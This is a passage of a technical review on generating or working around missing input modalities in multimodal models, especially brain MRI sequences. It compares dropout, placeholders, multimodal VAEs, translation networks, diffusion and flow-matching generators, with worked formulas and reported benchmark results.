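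The fifth remedy, multiple imputation, is the closest to a generator. It drew twenty versions of the missing values, conditioned on the observed ones, and averaged the resulting predictions. Its AUROC was 0.892, no better than the score from adding a yes-or-no indicator of missingness. With complete data, the models scored between 0.907 and 0.916, so even the real measurements would have added only about 0.02 to the indicator's score. The confidence intervals were wider than these differences, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

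Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, reached a similar result with larger models. Their baseline is a plain transformer that leaves missing modalities out of its attention step, which combines information across inputs. Three methods designed for missing modalities did not reliably beat this baseline on hospital data with laboratory values, chest X-rays and ECGs. One of them, IMDer, reconstructs missing features by diffusion.

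### Modality dropout step by step

Grøvik, Yi and colleagues used modality dropout in an earlier study, *Handling missing MRI sequences in deep learning segmentation of brain metastases* (2021). They trained on four sequences from 100 patients at one hospital. They tested on 55 patients from another hospital, which did not supply one of the four sequences.

The first step is to choose which modalities to drop. Grøvik and colleagues removed zero to three of the four sequences at random, keeping at least one because an entirely blank input would make training unstable. Öchsner and colleagues dropped only FLAIR, which makes sense when developers know what will be missing.

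Developers also have to choose how often to drop modalities during training. *Latent Space Guided Scenario Sampling for Multimodal Segmentation Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes the conventional method as drawing every combination equally often. Four modalities have 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty combinations, so the model would train on complete input only one time in 15, which is strange if most patients have all four scans. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026), on diagnosing faults in truck engines, drops each of three modalities with probability 0.2 and always keeps at least one, which leaves all three in place about half the time. The odds can also be set by hand. For one three-modality dataset, *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) uses 25% for complete input, 15% for each combination with one modality missing and 10% for each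 with two missing. Results differed little between rates of 35% and 50% in the FLAIR study, which suggests that the exact rate may matter little.

Zeros usually replace the dropped modality, but an encoder can turn a blank image into nonzero features. *F3-Net* (Taheri Otaghsara and Rahmanzadeh, 2025) therefore also sets the features from a blank image to zero at the deepest layer of its encoder. Removing sequences also shrinks the sums in a network's first layer, so Grøvik and colleagues multiplied the remaining inputs by 1/(1 − p), where p is the proportion of sequences removed. They applied this factor, which is 4/3 when one of four sequences is missing, both in training and in use.

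In these studies, dropout did almost no harm to performance when all inputs were present. In the FLAIR study, the median change in whole-tumour Dice was less than 0.05 points, within the 1.5-point margin set in advance. *PULSE* (2026), which records everyday activities with several body sensors, reports a small and statistically insignificant gain with complete input. Dropout helped more when motion capture was missing, raising the score by 0.056.

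It is less clear whether dropout beats a reduced-input model. Grøvik and colleagues obtained a Dice of 0.795 with dropout and 0.774 with the same kind of network trained only on the three available sequences. Dropout also reduced false detections of at least 10 mm³ from 7.0 to 3.6 per patient. In the FLAIR study, the reduced-input model scored slightly higher, by a median of 0.6 points for the whole tumour. A test of a generator should therefore compare it with both methods.

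### Learned placeholders and prompts

A learned placeholder replaces the zeros with a vector that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (2026) writes the features h of a modality as

h = m · E(x) + (1 − m) · t,

where x is the input, E is its encoder, t is the placeholder, and m is 1 if the modality is present and 0 if it is missing. Every patient who lacks the modality gets the same t, which therefore carries no information about the patient except that the modality is missing. In effect, it combines a constant fill with an indicator.

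*Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout* (Gu, Saito and Ma, 2025) compared placeholders with zeros in models that take chest CT scans and patient records. When only the CT scan was available, placeholders raised the AUROC for predicting cancer within a year from 0.707 to 0.741. The AUROC for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, barely changed, going from 0.797 to 0.796. The experiments used one random seed, so some of the gain in cancer prediction could be due to chance.

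Missing-aware prompts adapt a large pretrained transformer without retraining all of it. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Prompting with Missing Modalities for Visual Recognition*, kept the transformer fixed and added short sequences of learned vectors to several of its layers. Complete, text-only and image-only cases each have their own set of vectors. Training these vectors updates less than 1% as many parameters as training the whole model would.

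Prompts can also reduce performance. *AOEPT* (Lang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested Lee and colleagues' prompts on CLIP, a pretrained image and text model, with 90% of cases incomplete. Adding the prompts raised average accuracy at recognising food from 73.8% to 77.3%, but lowered AUROC for detecting hateful memes from 0.663 to 0.607.

Lang and colleagues also replaced their more elaborate prompts with a small network trained to reconstruct the missing modality. With text missing in 70% of cases, the network scored 1 to 4 points lower than the prompts on all three datasets. This is weak evidence against larger generators, because the network was deliberately small and could learn only from the 30% of cases that were complete.

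### A protocol for the comparison

Every method should be tested with the same inputs missing. Rheude and colleagues decide once which modalities each case lacks and keep that choice fixed throughout training. If the choice changes with every pass through the data, a model eventually trains on modalities that are supposed to be missing. The baselines also need as much tuning as the new method. None of the multimodal papers that Rheude and colleagues surveyed used hyperparameter tuning or significance tests, and only 21% gave error bars.

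Test patients must be absent from the training data of both the generator and the downstream model. Otherwise, the generator may have memorised the scan it is supposed to infer. Five-fold cross-validation therefore requires a new generator for each fold. Rheude and colleagues show what can happen without this separation. A method called AUG seemed to beat many others at recognising emotions in video, but the same people appeared in the training and test sets, and its developers had selected the model on the test set. When Rheude and colleagues corrected these problems and tuned all methods, AUG no longer beat the simple baseline.

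The patterns of missing data in a test should resemble those found in practice, and deleting modalities at random may not achieve this. In the training, validation and test sets of *Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences*, one hospital contributed 104 patients with low-grade tumours. Of these, 99 lacked plain T1 and 99 lacked T2, so at least 94 lacked both. Only two of the same hospital's 54 glioblastoma patients lacked T1. A classifier could therefore guess the tumour grade of this hospital's patients with 96% accuracy just from whether T1 was missing, but this rule would probably fail at other hospitals. Researchers should test on naturally incomplete cases where they can, and report results by hospital.

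Telling a small gain from chance requires several training runs with different random seeds. *Lluna* (2026) uses the same five seeds for every retrained method and gives a score for each combination of available inputs. Separate scores matter because the best remedy can depend on what is missing, which an average over all sequences would hide. For example, *Using a generative adversarial network to generate synthetic MRI images* recommends a generated scan when T2 is missing, but a three-sequence model when contrast T1 or FLAIR is missing.

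### An invented example

The scores below are invented accuracies, in percent, for a multimodal model when either modality A or modality B is missing. Each score stands for an average over five seeds, and a difference under one point counts as noise.

| Model and input | A missing | B missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, zeros | 60 | 59 |
| Frozen, mean | 66 | 61 |
| Frozen, copy of another modality | 74 | 60 |
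| Frozen, generated input | 86 | 76 |
| Reduced-input model | 90 | 71 |
| Retrained with dropout and an indicator | 90 | 71 |
| Retrained on generated input, with an indicator | 90 | 77 |
| Frozen, complete input | 93 | 93 |

Compared with zeros on the frozen model, the generator looks better for A, where it recovers 26 of the 33 lost points (79%), than for B, where it recovers 17 of 34 (50%). This ranking reverses against the stronger comparators. For A, the reduced-input model beats the frozen model with generated input by 4 points, and retraining on generated input only matches the reduced-input model. A developer who can retrain therefore has no reason to build a generator for A. If retraining isn't possible, the generator is still the best option, 12 points ahead of copying.

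For B, the generator adds 6 points even when every model can be retrained. That gain is due to generation, provided the reduced-input model had access to the same training data as the generator. The real modality would add another 16 points, so obtaining B, where still possible, would help far more than generating it.

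## Building a generator from a shared latent space

If simpler remedies don't perform well enough, a multimodal variational autoencoder is a common first choice of generator, because one trained model can fill in any modality from any combination of the others. Four MRI sequences can be partly missing in 14 ways, and training a separate generator for each would be a lot of work.

### The variational autoencoder

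A variational autoencoder (VAE) for a single modality consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder, connected by a short list of numbers, z. This list is called the latent variable because nobody observes it, and training determines what its numbers represent. The encoder takes an input x and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z, which together define a normal distribution q(z | x). The decoder takes a value of z and outputs a distribution p(x | z) over possible inputs, for instance an expected brightness for every pixel. The prior p(z) is the distribution of z before any input is observed, and is usually normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

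Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to real data. This is known as the evidence, and computing it means integrating over every possible z, which is intractable. Developers instead maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where the expectation is over values of z drawn from q(z | x).

The first term rewards reconstruction. The encoder processes x, the model samples a z, and the score is the log-probability the decoder assigns to the original x. If the decoder models pixel errors as normally distributed with a fixed variance, maximising this term is equivalent to minimising squared error.

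The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For one latent number with mean m and variance v, it equals ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v), which is zero only when m = 0 and v = 1. Without the penalty, the encoder could give each training case its own exact, isolated code, and the decoder would never learn to decode the values in between. Many developers multiply the penalty by a weight, β, to trade off the two terms.

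The log evidence, log p(x), exceeds the ELBO by KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)), where p(z | x) is the posterior implied by the decoder and prior. This divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is a lower bound, and it is tight when the encoder's distribution q(z | x) matches p(z | x).

### One latent variable for several modalities

A multimodal VAE has an encoder and a decoder for each modality, but only one z. It assumes that the modalities are independent of each other once z is known:

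p(x₁, …, x_M, z) = p(z) p(x₁ | z) ⋯ p(x_M | z).

The latent variable z therefore has to contain whatever the modalities have in common. For brain scans, that includes the position and size of the tumour, but not the random noise in each sequence.

This assumption makes incomplete cases usable for training. Wu and Goodman (2018), in *Multimodal Generative Models for Scalable Weakly-Supervised Learning*, sum the reconstruction term over the modalities that a case has and ignore the others:

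ELBO(X) = E[Σ log p(xᵢ | z)] − KL(q(z | X) ‖ p(z)),

where X is the set of modalities present.

To fill in a missing FLAIR scan, the model encodes the T1, contrast T1 and T2 scans, combines the results into one distribution over z, samples z, and runs the FLAIR decoder on the sample. *Learning Multimodal Energy-Based Model with Multimodal Variational Auto-Encoder via MCMC Revision* (2026) calls this kind of procedure standard for multimodal VAEs. Each new sample of z gives another completion.

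Combining the modalities is difficult because a separate encoder for every subset quickly becomes impractical as modalities are added. Wu and Goodman consider a set of face photographs with 18 labelled attributes, each treated as its own modality. An earlier design with an encoder for every subset would need 3.6 trillion encoder parameters, while one encoder per modality needs 10.9 million.

### Products, mixtures and mixtures of products

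Wu and Goodman's model, MVAE, multiplies the encoders' outputs, a method called a product of experts. They derive it from Bayes' rule. If the modalities are independent given z, the correct distribution over z is proportional to the product of the single-modality ones, divided by p(z) often enough that the prior counts only once. They avoid the division by training each encoder to output a factor q̃ that leaves out the prior:

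q(z | X) ∝ p(z) ∏ q̃(z | xᵢ).

When the factors are normal distributions, the combined precision (1 divided by the variance) is the sum of the factors' precisions. The combined mean is the average of their means, weighted by precision.

Suppose z is a single number with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, so its precision is 1. The encoder for the first modality outputs mean 2 and variance 0.5, which is a precision of 2. The total precision is 3, so the combined distribution has mean (0 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 3 = 1.33 and variance 1/3 = 0.33. If the encoder for a second modality outputs mean 1 and variance 0.25, which is a precision of 4, the total precision rises to 7. The mean is now (0 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 7 = 1.14 and the variance is 1/7 = 0.14.

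If the second modality is missing, the model leaves out that modality's factor. The prediction returns to a mean of 1.33 and a variance of 0.33, and appropriately becomes less certain. Multigrate, a model for cell data, does the same by setting the missing factor to 1, according to *A technical review of multi-omics data integration methods*.

The combined variance depends only on the precisions, so it is just as small when the encoders disagree as when they agree. If the second encoder had output a mean of −5 with the same variance of 0.25, the result would have mean −2.29 and variance 0.14, a confident answer that neither modality supports. *Variational Mixture-of-Experts Autoencoders for Multi-Modal Deep Generative Models* (Shi et al., 2019) objects that any encoder in a product can effectively veto the others by assigning low density, and that training often leaves some encoders overconfident.

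Using a product also creates a training problem, because many different sets of factors have the same product. A model trained only on complete cases can learn a good product from encoders that are useless individually. Wu and Goodman therefore add the ELBO of each single modality and of a few random subsets at every training step. But Daunhawer, Sutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Limitations of Multimodal VAEs* that these extra terms reconstruct only the modalities in the subset. *Mixture-of-experts VAEs can disregard variation in surjective multimodal data* (2022) also notes that MVAE does not explicitly optimise the probability of one modality given another, which imputation needs.

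Shi and colleagues' model, MMVAE, averages the distributions instead, which makes it a mixture of experts:

q(z | X) = (1/M) Σ q(z | xᵢ).

Each sample from this mixture comes from the encoder of one modality, chosen at random. During training, the z from that single modality has to reconstruct all M modalities, so training covers cross-generation directly. This takes M² decoder passes per case. However, a mixture does not combine evidence across modalities, so even with three MRI sequences available, each generated FLAIR scan depends on only one of them.

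The mixture of products of experts (MoPoE), by Sutter and colleagues, averages over products. *A survey of multimodal deep generative models* (2022) describes it as a generalisation of both earlier methods. Counting only the non-empty subsets A of modalities, its formula is

q(z | X) = (1/(2^M − 1)) Σ q_product(z | x_A).

Some draws of z can now use all the available evidence, but the number of products grows exponentially with the number of modalities, from 3 for two modalities to 31 for five. The table applies each formula to the two encoders in the example. Only the MVAE row includes the prior.

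| Combination | Both modalities present | Second modality missing |
|---|---|---|
| Product (MVAE) | mean 1.14, variance 0.14 | mean 1.33, variance 0.33 |
| Mixture (MMVAE) | mean 1.50, variance 0.63 | mean 2.00, variance 0.50 |
| Mixture of products (MoPoE) | mean 1.44, variance 0.48 | mean 2.00, variance 0.50 |

Adding the second modality makes the mixture's distribution wider than that of either encoder alone.

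### Why the outputs are blurred or unrelated

Daunhawer and colleagues prove that training on subsets has a cost which no network can remove. Let ω_A be the share of training in which the encoder receives only the subset A. The objective then falls short of the true expected log-probability of the data by at least

Δ = Σ ω_A H(X_rest | X_A),

where H(X_rest | X_A) is the conditional entropy, the amount of information in the remaining modalities that A does not determine. The proof assumes discrete data, such as pixel values.

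Suppose two images show the same digit, with each image's background drawn independently from eight equally likely ones. Each image contains log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information that the other does not. For MMVAE, Δ is ½ × 3 + ½ × 3 = 3 bits. For MoPoE, which gives the encoder both images a third of the time, Δ is 2 bits. For an MVAE trained only on the full product, Δ is zero.

The lost bits appear as blur. When the encoder has received only the first image, the decoder cannot infer the second background, so it outputs the average of all eight, which minimizes squared error. This is in effect mean filling for the part it cannot predict. The blur itself loses no information about the case, because no generator could recover that background. It is still harmful because an average of eight backgrounds looks like none of them, and a frozen downstream model has never received such an input.

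Daunhawer and colleagues trained more than 400 models to test the theory. The best mixture-based models had an FID more than 60 points worse than a VAE trained on a single modality on two synthetic digit datasets, and about 30 points worse on photographs of birds. The gap grew with the number of modalities. MVAE trained without subsets matched the single-modality VAE in image quality, but its outputs were less coherent, meaning their content matched the observed modalities less often.

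On one of the synthetic datasets, which has small digits at random positions, none of the models could generate coherent images from the other modalities, and most outputs contained no digit. Generated scans might omit small tumours in the same way, although aligned MRI scans are an easier case because the tumour is in the same place in every sequence.

In another failure, the decoder generates sharp, realistic scans that, in the extreme case, have nothing to do with the patient. A sufficiently flexible decoder can ignore z and reproduce the overall distribution of its modality. The encoder can then output the prior for every input, which brings the KL penalty to zero. Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2023) argue in *Multi-modal Latent Diffusion* that multimodal VAEs drift towards this collapse even though using z would give a better objective.

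Bounoua and colleagues measured coherence on pairs of handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers by generating one from the other and using a pretrained classifier to check whether the digits matched. When generating photographs from handwriting, MMVAE matched the digit 11.7% of the time, MoPoE 12.3% and MVAE 48.2%, where guessing would give 10%. In the other direction, MMVAE reached 67.6% and MVAE 28.6%. Bounoua and colleagues had reimplemented these rival models, and Shi and colleagues show MMVAE producing matching digits on the same kind of pairs, so the near-chance results may partly reflect the implementation. But *Enhancing Unimodal Latent Representations in Multimodal VAEs through Iterative Amortized Inference* (2024) also reports that mixture-based models can fail at cross-generation with just two modalities.

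### Private latents and better combinations

One approach is to give each modality a private latent variable for the details it does not share. MMVAE+, by Palumbo and colleagues, combines a shared z with a private hᵢ for each modality. *A tutorial on multi-view autoencoders using the multi-view-AE library* (2024) explains that the encoded hᵢ helps to reconstruct only its own modality. To generate any other modality, the model draws that modality's private part from a prior. The decoder can then produce one plausible background instead of averaging all of them.

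For imputation, this works well if the private part contains only things like noise and texture. But if the available sequences can't predict whether a tumour takes up contrast, the enhancement may end up in the private part too. The model would then add or omit a bright rim at random, and the image would still look sharp and convincing.

Another reply changes how the encoders combine. HELVAE, from Vo and Valera (2026), in *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders*, lies between a product and a mixture:

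q(z | X) ∝ (Σ √q(z | xᵢ))².

Expanding the square gives each encoder's own distribution plus a term for each pair of encoders, which is large only where their distributions agree. HELVAE approximates the result with a single normal distribution and trains without subsets. Vo and Valera compared it with earlier models on generating bird photographs from captions, averaging results over three random seeds.

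| Model | Coherence (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MVAE | 0.233 | 149 |
| MMVAE | 0.688 | 226 |
| MoPoE | 0.675 | 202 |
| MMVAE+ | 0.720 | 165 |
| HELVAE | 0.750 | 158 |

Apart from MVAE's, the coherence scores are too close to rank, given that HELVAE's has a standard deviation of 0.105. The FID differences are much larger than their standard deviations, so private latents and the new combination made the images more realistic here. On photographs of faces, though, MMVAE+ had the worst FID of the seven models tested when generating one modality from the other, while MVAE had the best and HELVAE the second best.

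HELVAE also made better use of extra inputs. On a digit dataset with five modalities, its generated images improved as it received more of the other modalities, while MoPoE's got worse. For a hospital that usually has three of four sequences, performance with several inputs matters more than performance with one.

### Diffusion over the latents

Bounoua and colleagues replace the shared latent with a separate code for each modality. They train an ordinary autoencoder on each modality independently, so that no modality interferes with another's reconstruction, and concatenate the codes. A diffusion model then learns the codes' joint distribution. *Score-Based Multimodal Autoencoder* (2023) uses a similar design.

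To fill in a missing modality, the system encodes the available ones and holds their codes fixed. It starts the missing code as random noise, denoises it with the fixed codes as a guide, and decodes the result. During training, the researchers choose at random which codes to hold fixed, and the network receives a vector of times that indicates which codes are noisy and by how much, so a single network learns to handle every pattern of missing modalities.

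On the digit pairs, the diffusion system generated the correct digit 83.8% of the time from handwriting to photographs and 79.1% in the other direction. No VAE in the comparison did well in both directions. MVTCAE, the best VAE from handwriting to photographs, reached 82.0% in that direction but only 49.8% in the other. On a dataset of digit images, pen movements and spoken digits, the diffusion system generated the correct sound from an image 97.6% of the time, against 92.6% for the best VAE. A version of MMVAE+ did slightly better at generating an image from a sound, with 89.8% against the diffusion system's 88.9%.

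The autoencoders still limit what the system can produce. When Bounoua and colleagues generated bird images from captions, a stronger image autoencoder improved the results considerably. *Multimodal ELBO with Diffusion Decoders* (2024) puts the diffusion model in the decoder instead and keeps the shared z.

### Single-cell data and the limits of reconstruction

These tests used digits, birds and faces, but biologists regularly use joint latent models for single-cell data. They can measure a cell's RNA, its surface proteins, and its chromatin accessibility, which shows which stretches of DNA are open. Many studies have several of these measurements for a modest set of cells and only one for a much larger set.

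*Integrating Spatial Proteogenomics in Cancer Research* describes how totalVI places RNA and surface proteins in one latent space and models the noise of each separately. MultiVI does the same for RNA and chromatin, and accepts partly paired data. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* warns that a model may overstate its certainty if it treats partly paired data as fully paired. *Robust integration of single-cell datasets with imbalanced modality composition* criticises totalVI and MultiVI for being restricted to particular pairs of modalities.

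*Unifying multimodal single-cell data with a mixture-of-experts β-variational autoencoder framework* (Ashford, Enright and colleagues, 2026) presents UniVI, a more flexible model that adds a penalty when two encoders give different distributions for the same cell. On 112,359 test blood cells, Ashford and colleagues labelled each cell's type in one modality using its nearest neighbours from the other modality in the latent space. Accuracy was about 96% in both directions. Rare types did worse, and the F1 score, which balances missed cells against false matches, averaged 0.73 to 0.76 across types.

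Generating the actual measurements was much harder. On mouse skin cells, the RNA values that UniVI generated from chromatin had an average per-gene correlation of 0.13 with the real values. Their mean squared error was 0.994, compared with about 1 for filling in each gene's average. Single-cell measurements are very noisy, so even an excellent generator would score poorly on individual genes. The generated data did recover broad differences between cell types, but it was almost no better than mean filling for estimating the value of one gene in one cell.

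The labelling test did not use a decoder. A developer who only needs a label can train the predictor directly on z instead of generating the missing modality, which also avoids showing readers invented measurements.

Even z may lack information the task requires, because the ELBO weights the reconstruction of each feature by its effect on the data. With a squared-error decoder, omitting the tumour rim in the earlier PSNR example adds no more to the loss than getting the brightness of the whole image wrong by 2%. Wu and Goodman had a version of this problem with an image and a label as the two modalities, and multiplied the label's reconstruction term by 50.

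A benchmark of 40 single-cell methods, *Multitask benchmarking of single-cell multimodal omics integration methods* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the concern is justified. Data imputed by scMM, a mixture-of-experts VAE, resembled the real measurements but did not help with clustering or classifying cells. Another method, sciPENN, showed the opposite pattern.

The obvious remedy is to add the label to the training objective. PRIMO goes furthest, removing the reconstruction term. CMMD, an earlier model, adds a prediction term to a multimodal VAE, but Madaan and colleagues note that it assumes every modality is present in every training case. It therefore loses one of the main advantages of a shared latent space, the ability to train on incomplete cases.

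## Building a generator by translation, diffusion or flow matching

A multimodal VAE compresses the information about a patient into one latent variable, and its outputs are often blurred or unrelated to the inputs. Translation networks, diffusion models and flow-matching models can instead generate the missing modality directly from the observed ones.

### Direct translation

The simplest of these generators is a network trained on complete cases to generate the missing modality from the observed ones. The standard design for images is pix2pix, which Phillip Isola and colleagues published in 2017. Its generator is a U-Net, which shrinks an image through a series of layers and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second.

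In *BraSyn 2023 challenge*, Baltruschat, Janbakhshi and Lenga (2024) used pix2pix to generate a missing MRI sequence from the other three, and won the competition that Li and colleagues describe. To generate each slice, their network takes the corresponding slice and its two neighbours from each available sequence, nine images in all. Because slices generated one by one may not line up in three dimensions, the researchers generate each volume in nine orientations and average the results.

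As before, O is the observed input and U the missing one, and g is the generator. The basic training loss is the average absolute error over all pixels:

L₁ = E|U − g(O)|.

Absolute error is lowest on average when the generator outputs the median of the plausible values at each pixel. Suppose that among patients whose other three scans look the same, 40% have a tumour rim on contrast T1 that is brighter than its surroundings by 30% of the intensity range. The median has no rim, so the best output under this loss omits it for all of these patients. Under squared error, the best output is the mean, which gives them all a faint rim that is brighter than its surroundings by 12% of the range.

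A tumour that fills 2% of an image gets only 2% of the weight in this loss. Baltruschat and colleagues therefore tried a masked version, which averages the error separately over the tumour and the healthy tissue and weights the two averages equally. It raised PSNR inside the tumour from 20.96 to 21.92 decibels for contrast-enhanced T1, but lowered it for the other three sequences.

Pix2pix adds an adversarial loss to sharpen the output. A second network, the discriminator D, learns to output 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones, while the generator learns to make D output 1. In the version that Baltruschat and colleagues use, D minimises

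E(D(U) − 1)² + E(D(g(O)))²,

and the generator minimises E(D(g(O)) − 1)². A faint rim is easy to classify as fake, because real scans have a full rim or none, so this loss pushes the generator towards one or the other. It does not reward picking the right one. In these formulas D receives an image without O, so a sharp scan of a different patient would score equally well. The pixel loss is what ties the output to the patient, and developers therefore combine the two.

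Adding the adversarial loss to the masked pixel loss lowered PSNR in seven of eight comparisons (tumour and healthy tissue for each of four sequences). PSNR is based on squared error, which favours averaged predictions, so a lower score is weak evidence against the sharper scans.

Baltruschat and colleagues also tested three other losses. An SSIM loss rewards matching local structure. A perceptual loss compares the features that a pretrained image network extracts from the real and generated scans. A frequency loss uses the Fourier transform to compare the strength of coarse and fine patterns in the two scans, which rewards the right amount of detail regardless of its location. Compared with the masked pixel loss alone, combining all five losses raised SSIM inside the tumour from 0.691 to 0.790 for T2, but only from 0.645 to 0.656 for contrast T1. One would expect the small gain for contrast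 T1 if the other sequences contain little information about contrast enhancement, since changing the loss can't add information that the inputs lack.

Each of these networks produces one fixed sequence from three fixed inputs. In *Med-K2N*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a successor that takes any K sequences and produces N others. It starts with the features of one input and adds those of the others one at a time, with weights that depend on the requested output.

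When several targets share a network, a request for T1 can produce an image that looks like T2. Yuan and colleagues add two loss terms to discourage this. One uses a pretrained image-text model and rewards an image for being closer to a written description of the right sequence than to descriptions of the others. The other rewards an image for being closer to a real scan of the right sequence than to scans of the others. An image can satisfy the text term and still lack the patient's tumour, so training also needs the pixel loss.

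### Conditional diffusion, step by step

A pix2pix network gives one completion per case, whereas a diffusion model can give many. The formulas below follow *Enhancing Foundation VLM Robustness to Missing Modality* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose system is a worked example later in this section.

Training needs cases in which U is present. At each training step, the developer's code picks a random noise level t between 1 and T and mixes U with Gaussian noise ε:

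U_t = √a_t · U + √(1 − a_t) · ε.

The number a_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest, where U_t is practically pure noise. A network ε_θ receives the noisy version, the noise level and the observed modalities, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

L = E‖ε − ε_θ(U_t, t, O)‖².

To fill in a missing modality, the system starts with pure noise at level T. The network predicts the noise, which gives an estimate of the clean modality:

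Û = (U_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ) / √a_t.

The system then mixes this estimate with the predicted noise at the next lower level,

U_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) · Û + √(1 − a_(t−1)) · ε_θ,

and repeats the process until no noise is left.

For a single pixel with a true value of 0.8, a noise value of 0.5 and a_t = 0.36, the noisy value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the estimated pixel value is (0.88 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 0.8. If it predicts 0.4 instead of 0.5, the estimate is about 0.93. At the next level, with a = 0.64, the correct prediction gives a noisy value of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94, and the network makes a new prediction from that value.

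Although the loss is a squared error, the final output is one of the possible images rather than their average. At high noise levels, the estimate contains the faint 12% rim because the noisy image looks almost the same with or without a rim. Each step removes only a little noise, and the partly cleaned image increasingly resembles one case or the other. A perfectly trained model would end with a full rim in 40% of its draws and none in the rest. Which one appears depends on the random noise, so any single draw may show a false lesion or omit a real one.

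The simplest way to give the network the observed modalities is to stack them with the noisy target as extra channels. Other designs convert them to features that the network uses through cross-attention, or leave a pretrained diffusion model unchanged and train a side network, called a ControlNet, that feeds it information about the patient.

### cWDM, a diffusion model for whole MRI volumes

*cWDM* (Friedrich, Durrer and colleagues, 2024) applies this procedure to whole 3D scans using a conditional wavelet diffusion model. A scan of 240 × 240 × 155 voxels holds only 8.9 million numbers, but a network layer that computes 64 feature maps at that resolution needs about 2.3 gigabytes of memory, and a deep network has dozens of layers.

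cWDM therefore works on wavelet coefficients. The Haar wavelet transform replaces two neighbouring values with a sum and a difference, up to scaling. For the values 10 and 6, one can store the average, 8, and half the difference, 2, and recover the originals as 8 + 2 and 8 − 2. Doing this along all three axes turns a volume into eight volumes of half the width, height and depth. One holds local averages and the other seven hold edges and texture. Nothing is lost, and the network has one eighth as many positions to process.

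When FLAIR is missing, cWDM transforms the other three sequences into 24 half-size volumes and stacks them with eight volumes of noise, making 32 input channels. The network estimates the eight clean FLAIR volumes rather than the noise, which is equivalent because each determines the other through the formula for Û. The network receives the same 24 volumes at each of 1,000 steps, and the inverse transform then turns the result into a scan. cWDM needs a separate network for each of the four sequences that might be missing.

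| Generated sequence | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 29.74 | 0.956 |
| Contrast T1 | 27.31 | 0.936 |
| T2 | 28.86 | 0.952 |
| FLAIR | 27.83 | 0.935 |

Contrast T1 has the lowest PSNR, as it does for many generators. Friedrich and colleagues report no segmentation scores, so these numbers cannot show whether the generated scans help a downstream model.

They are also hard to compare with other studies. *C-WFDM* (Yasinzai, Mito and Pedersen, 2026) tested cWDM and pix2pix on a similar set of brain tumour scans. cWDM had the higher PSNR for all three sequences tested, for instance 23.81 against 21.42 decibels for contrast T1. But for T2, its PSNR was 20.47 decibels, more than 8 below the figure in the table, and its SSIM was lower than pix2pix's. A gap that large probably comes from differences in set-up, such as how each group scaled the intensities or trained the network.

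### Flow matching and why it needs fewer steps

Flow matching also turns noise into data, but trains on straight paths between them. Time t now runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the real modality:

U_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · U.

The velocity along this path is constant and equal to U − ε. A network v_θ learns to predict it by minimising

L = E‖v_θ(U_t, t, O) − (U − ε)‖².

To generate a completion, the system starts from noise and repeatedly moves a short distance along the predicted velocity:

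U_(t+Δ) = U_t + Δ · v_θ(U_t, t, O).

If the velocity were constant along the whole route, one step with Δ = 1 would be exact. A curved route needs many short steps because the direction changes. Straight training paths keep the routes straighter, so flow matching usually needs fewer steps than diffusion. *MOSAIC-Flow* (Zhu, Peng and Yuan, 2026) generates a 3D scan in 20 steps, with two network calls per step, while cWDM uses 1,000 steps.

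The routes are not perfectly straight, because training paths from different patients cross, and where they cross the network can only learn their average velocity. At t = 0, U_t is pure noise and carries no information about U, so the best prediction of the velocity is E[U | O] − ε. Adding this to ε in a single step gives E[U | O], the average of all plausible scans, which has the same faint rim as the output of a translation network trained on squared error. If sampling takes several smaller steps instead, the later ones move the sample toward one particular scan.

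Starting closer to the target also shortens the path. *WFM* (Tur, Stojkovic and Bagci, 2026) starts from the mean of the three observed sequences instead of noise, again in wavelet space. This mean already shows the patient's ventricles and cortical folds, so the network only has to learn the change in contrast. One network call gave an average PSNR of 26.72 decibels, and four calls gave 26.80.

It is less impressive than it looks that additional steps add almost nothing, because the starting point is fixed once O is known. The argument about the first step therefore applies here too, and the best single step again produces E[U | O]. In effect, one-step WFM is a translation network trained on squared error. It also produces the same completion every time, so developers could not use it, as they can use PRIMO, to estimate how much the prediction depends on the missing scan. This account fits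 Tur and colleagues' report that tumour cores sometimes lacked detail where enhancement was hard to predict from the other sequences.

In the WFM paper's comparison, WFM is faster than cWDM but its PSNR is 1.6 decibels lower. The cWDM scores there match the ones that Friedrich and colleagues published for whole volumes, while WFM's own scores cover only the brain. Including the empty air around the brain raises PSNR, because air is easy to generate. If the brain fills a fifth of the volume and the air is perfect, the increase is 7 decibels. The true difference in quality is therefore unknown, and WFM may even be more accurate by this measure.

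### One model for every pattern of absence

Unlike a multimodal VAE, translation, diffusion and flow-matching networks do not automatically accept any combination of inputs. *Contrast-X* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that handling N inputs with dedicated models would take around 2^N models.

The usual solution is to hide a different modality at each training step and pass the network an availability mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs are present. MOSAIC-Flow shows how this works with eight MRI sequences. For each training case, the code picks one sequence as the target, and the network receives

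- the real scan X_k for each sequence k that is available, and
- the mixture (1 − t) · ε + t · X_k for the target.

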